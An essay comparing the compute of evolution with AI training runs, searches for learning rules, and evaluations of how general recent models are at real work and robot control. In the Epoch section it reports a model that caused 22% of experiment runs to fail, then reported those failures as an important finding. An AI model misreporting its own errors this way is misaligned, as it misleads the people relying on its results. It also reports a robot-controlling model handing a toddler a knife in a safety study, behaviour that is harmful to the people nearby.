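If the essay is right, engineers can't find H by searching either. They would have to copy it from the human brain, and could then improve only E.

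Several readers objected. One pointed out that a problem can be exponentially hard in general and still be manageable at the size that matters, and the author agreed that human-level AI might be feasible for this reason. The same reader asked why the argument wouldn't also rule out programs that play chess or recognise objects, which already existed. The author answered that narrow programs don't do anything like Solomonoff induction, while people are good at finding patterns of every kind. Another reader thought the hard step must have come earlier in evolution, since chimpanzees already show self-awareness and solve problems.

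A more technical objection concerned the measure of complexity. The essay uses the length of a program plus the logarithm of its running time:

min over p of [ℓ(p) + log₂ T(p)]

where p is any program that outputs the design, ℓ(p) is its length in bits and T(p) is how long it runs. The logarithm makes time almost free. As the reader noted, a search lasting 2¹⁰⁰ years adds only about 160 bits, which is much less than the several kilobytes, or tens of thousands of bits, needed to write down a large problem. A low score on this measure therefore doesn't mean that anyone could finish the search. The author later called the essay's treatment of observation selection "unforgivably oversimplified".

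The success of language models is evidence against the essay's prediction that nobody could build a general system without studying the brain in detail, but it doesn't quite refute it. Those models learned from text that people wrote. If H exists, that text is partly its output, and the models may have picked up some of H from it. The Ingenia theorem doesn't rule this out. A system that became general without any human data would be much stronger evidence against a hard module.

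### The cost of rerunning evolution

Shulman and Bostrom estimated how much computation it would take to simulate the evolution of nervous systems. They started with insects, because there are so many of them. About 10¹⁹ insects with 10⁵ neurons each, as in a fruit fly, have 10²⁴ neurons in total. Adding other animals brings this to perhaps 10²⁵. Before farming, all people had fewer than 10¹⁸ neurons in total.

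Simulating one neuron for one second takes about 1,000 arithmetic operations with a very simple model and 1.2 million with an electrically realistic one. More detail could multiply the higher figure by up to 10,000, and models that treat groups of neurons together could divide the lower one by up to 1,000. Shulman and Bostrom calculated that a computer would need to do between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴ operations per second to simulate a billion years of evolution in one year. Their inputs seem to give about 10³⁴ at the low end, so 10³¹ may be too low. The fastest computer at the time could do 10¹⁶, and they judged that even a century of progress at the usual rate wouldn't close the gap.

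These figures are speeds, and a year has about 3 × 10⁷ seconds, so the whole simulation would take between 3 × 10³⁸ and 3 × 10⁵¹ operations. These totals can be compared with AI training runs, which people also measure in total operations. The research group Epoch AI lists Grok 4, from 2025, as the largest run it knows of, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. It lists 1.5 × 10²⁶ for Claude Opus 4 but marks this figure as speculative.

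| Search | Total operations |
|---|---|
| Evolution, highest estimate | 3 × 10⁵¹ |
| Evolution, lowest estimate | 3 × 10³⁸ |
| Training Grok 4 | 5 × 10²⁶ |
| Training Claude Opus 4 | 1.5 × 10²⁶ |

Even the lowest estimate for evolution is about 600 billion times the figure for Grok 4. Newer models may have used more, since the computation used for leading language models has grown about fivefold each year since 2020, but developers rarely publish the numbers. Epoch AI projects about 30 models above 10²⁶ operations by the start of 2027. At fivefold annual growth, a training run would reach the lowest estimate for evolution in about 17 years, but much of that growth has come from increased spending, which can't keep rising at the same rate for long.

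Engineers wouldn't need to copy evolution's waste, either. Much of natural selection acted on things like immune systems, and it often worked against intelligence because big brains use a lot of energy and take a long time to mature. Shulman and Bostrom thought that avoiding such inefficiencies might save 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude of compute, and that nobody could say which. If the saving is 5 orders of magnitude, even the lowest estimate for rerunning evolution is still millions of times larger than the compute used to train Grok 4, but if it is 25, even the highest estimate is smaller. We therefore can't tell from these estimates whether rerunning evolution is feasible.

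### What people supplied

Gradient descent started with a great deal that people had already found, while evolution started with no brains, so the table does not show that gradient descent is at least 600 billion times better than evolution at finding general intelligence.

Human designers supplied the learning rule and the network design, which came out of decades of trial and error. This search continues and uses a lot of computation. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that the big companies run large numbers of experiments to find training recipes that work before they commit to a long run. Recipes may matter as much as size. Grok 4 trained on more data than any earlier model, but people didn't consider it much better than smaller models such as GPT-5, and some suspect that it lacked its rivals' improvements in method. The computation total for a final training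 run doesn't include any of this trial and error.

The data may be the largest contribution. A language model learns from trillions of words written by an already intelligent species. The text contains arguments, proofs, recipes and explanations, and people wrote much of it to teach. Natural selection had no comparable data to learn from. A full account of the search that produced Grok 4 would have to include at least some of the computation that evolution used to produce the people who wrote this text.

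The two searches also produce different things. Evolution produces a genome. The human genome has about 3 billion letters, or 750 megabytes at two bits per letter, which isn't nearly enough to specify every connection in a brain. Adults learn most of what they know after birth. Training produces finished parameters, and a trillion of them take up a terabyte even at one byte each. Evolution is therefore more like the search for a good learning method than like a training run, which is closer to one person's education.

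The comparison is still useful. Evolution shows what a search can do with very poor feedback and no teacher, given enormous resources and perhaps some luck, while training shows what is possible with gradient information for every parameter and a large body of human writing to learn from. Neither shows how hard it would be for a search with good feedback to find general intelligence without an intelligent species to learn from, or how much of evolution's work gradient descent would have to repeat.

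### Searching for the learning rule

If people's contribution makes the comparison difficult, researchers can have a computer search for some of what people supplied, as they have done with learning rules.

In 2020, Esteban Real and colleagues at Google built AutoML-Zero, a system that evolved whole learning programs from basic mathematical operations. Each program had one part that set up its memory, one that made a prediction, and one that updated the memory using the right answer. All three parts started empty. The search repeatedly copied the better programs, made small random changes such as adding an instruction or altering a number, and tested the new programs on simple image-classification tasks.

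Even for a simple task, as few as one in 10¹² candidate programs might be acceptable, so the researchers made testing fast enough to check up to 10,000 programs per second on each processor core. The search first found linear models and later a small neural network trained by gradient descent. It then found refinements that people had also invented, such as adding noise to the inputs and averaging the parameters over time.

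This shows that a blind search can rediscover gradient descent, which is some evidence that the learning rule isn't very hard to find. However, the researchers chose the operations, the three-part structure and the tasks. The tasks were tiny, and the programs were far simpler than anything that could learn a language.

In 2025, Junhyuk Oh and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a more practical result in *Nature*. They searched for a reinforcement learning rule in the form of a neural network, which took as input an agent's actions, predictions and rewards and produced targets for the agent to move towards. Many agents learned to play video games using the rule, and an outer search adjusted it by gradient descent to increase the reward they earned.

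The search used 57 Atari games as its training set and found a rule that beat the best human-designed ones on those games. The rule also did well on games not used in the search. A second version, found with 103 games and other environments, did even better on unfamiliar ones, much as networks in the task-diversity experiments became more general when their training tasks varied more. The search for the first rule used about a thousand chip cores for less than three days. Even at full speed, those cores would have performed roughly 10²² operations, less than a ten-thousandth of the number used to train Grok 4.

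The rule is more general than the systems it produces. An agent that uses it to learn one Atari game can play only that game, just as AlphaZero's method produced separate networks for chess and Go. People also supplied much of the setup, including the agents' basic design, the games and the gradient descent that improved the rule. The result makes it more plausible that a search can find general learning methods without a person inventing them, at least when the search can test each candidate on many tasks with clear scores.

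### How general the results are so far

Whether human design has already found a general system depends on the standard. Today's leading models do many tasks that nobody built them for, which makes them general in the sense used here, but they aren't yet as general as a person. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) judges Claude Fable 5.2 to be "almost" as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that people do on a computer. He stops short of a full yes because the model still falls well behind people in parts of many tasks. His standard also leaves out physical work and most whole jobs.

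Benchmarks may exaggerate how close the models are to general intelligence, since many cover only work that is easy to grade. Epoch AI has therefore tested models on its own staff's work, such as planning research and designing charts, and marked them by the standards it applies to employees. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the best models in October met 65% of the criteria on average. A manager would still have sent back every piece of work. The models did better at coding and data analysis than at open-ended tasks. When asked to run a small experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models it was testing.

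In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six newer models in November, and none met the employee standard either. The six included Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which had the two highest scores on Epoch's index of benchmark results.

One organisation's work is a small sample, but results on freelance projects are similar. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Fable 5, an earlier model, completed 15.8% of a varied set of projects to a standard that a client would accept, up from 2.5% for the best system when the test was first released. The models can attempt nearly all of this work and are improving quickly, but their results usually fall below that standard.

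Controlling a robot is a harder test of generality for language models, because they learn mostly from text and images. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes ten household and industrial tasks for a simulated humanoid with 29 joints and three-fingered hands. Each model practised each task five times, kept only the notes and code it had written, and then attempted the task in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and layouts. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 attempts, Fable 5.2 in 43 and GPT-6.2 Sol in 41.

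The results were uneven. Astra never failed at playing a tune on a toy piano, adding on an abacus or fitting a part onto a cart, and every model could walk the robot to its goal. But in 90 attempts the models got only five dishes into the dishwasher rack, and none got a single item of laundry into the washing machine, which would be easy for a person who could solve a chess puzzle and then move the right piece.

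Even so, Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) now ranks general language models first and second on its index of robot control, ahead of every system built for robots. Playground, which sells robot evaluations, adds that most tasks on real robots remain unsolved. The change was fast. Anthropic had found earlier that frontier models couldn't control a humanoid without a separately trained controller, and mostly failed when they had to drive the joints themselves. When GPT-6 Astra came out in September 2026, OpenAI advertised its skill with computers and 3D models. *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026) describes how an OpenAI employee then connected it to a cheap robot arm and some brushes, and after five tries it painted a good picture of the Golden Gate Bridge. One would expect this kind of transfer from a general system and not from a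 collection of unrelated skills, though OpenAI hasn't published enough about the training to rule out practice with robots.

Transfer can also fail when safety is at stake. In *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*, Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026) gave five Claude models six everyday situations, first as written questions and then as tasks for a simulated robot. The models nearly always behaved well in writing. When controlling the robot, they often misunderstood their surroundings, and the small model Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 runs. The researchers designed the situations to expose failures, so the rate in ordinary use would be lower.
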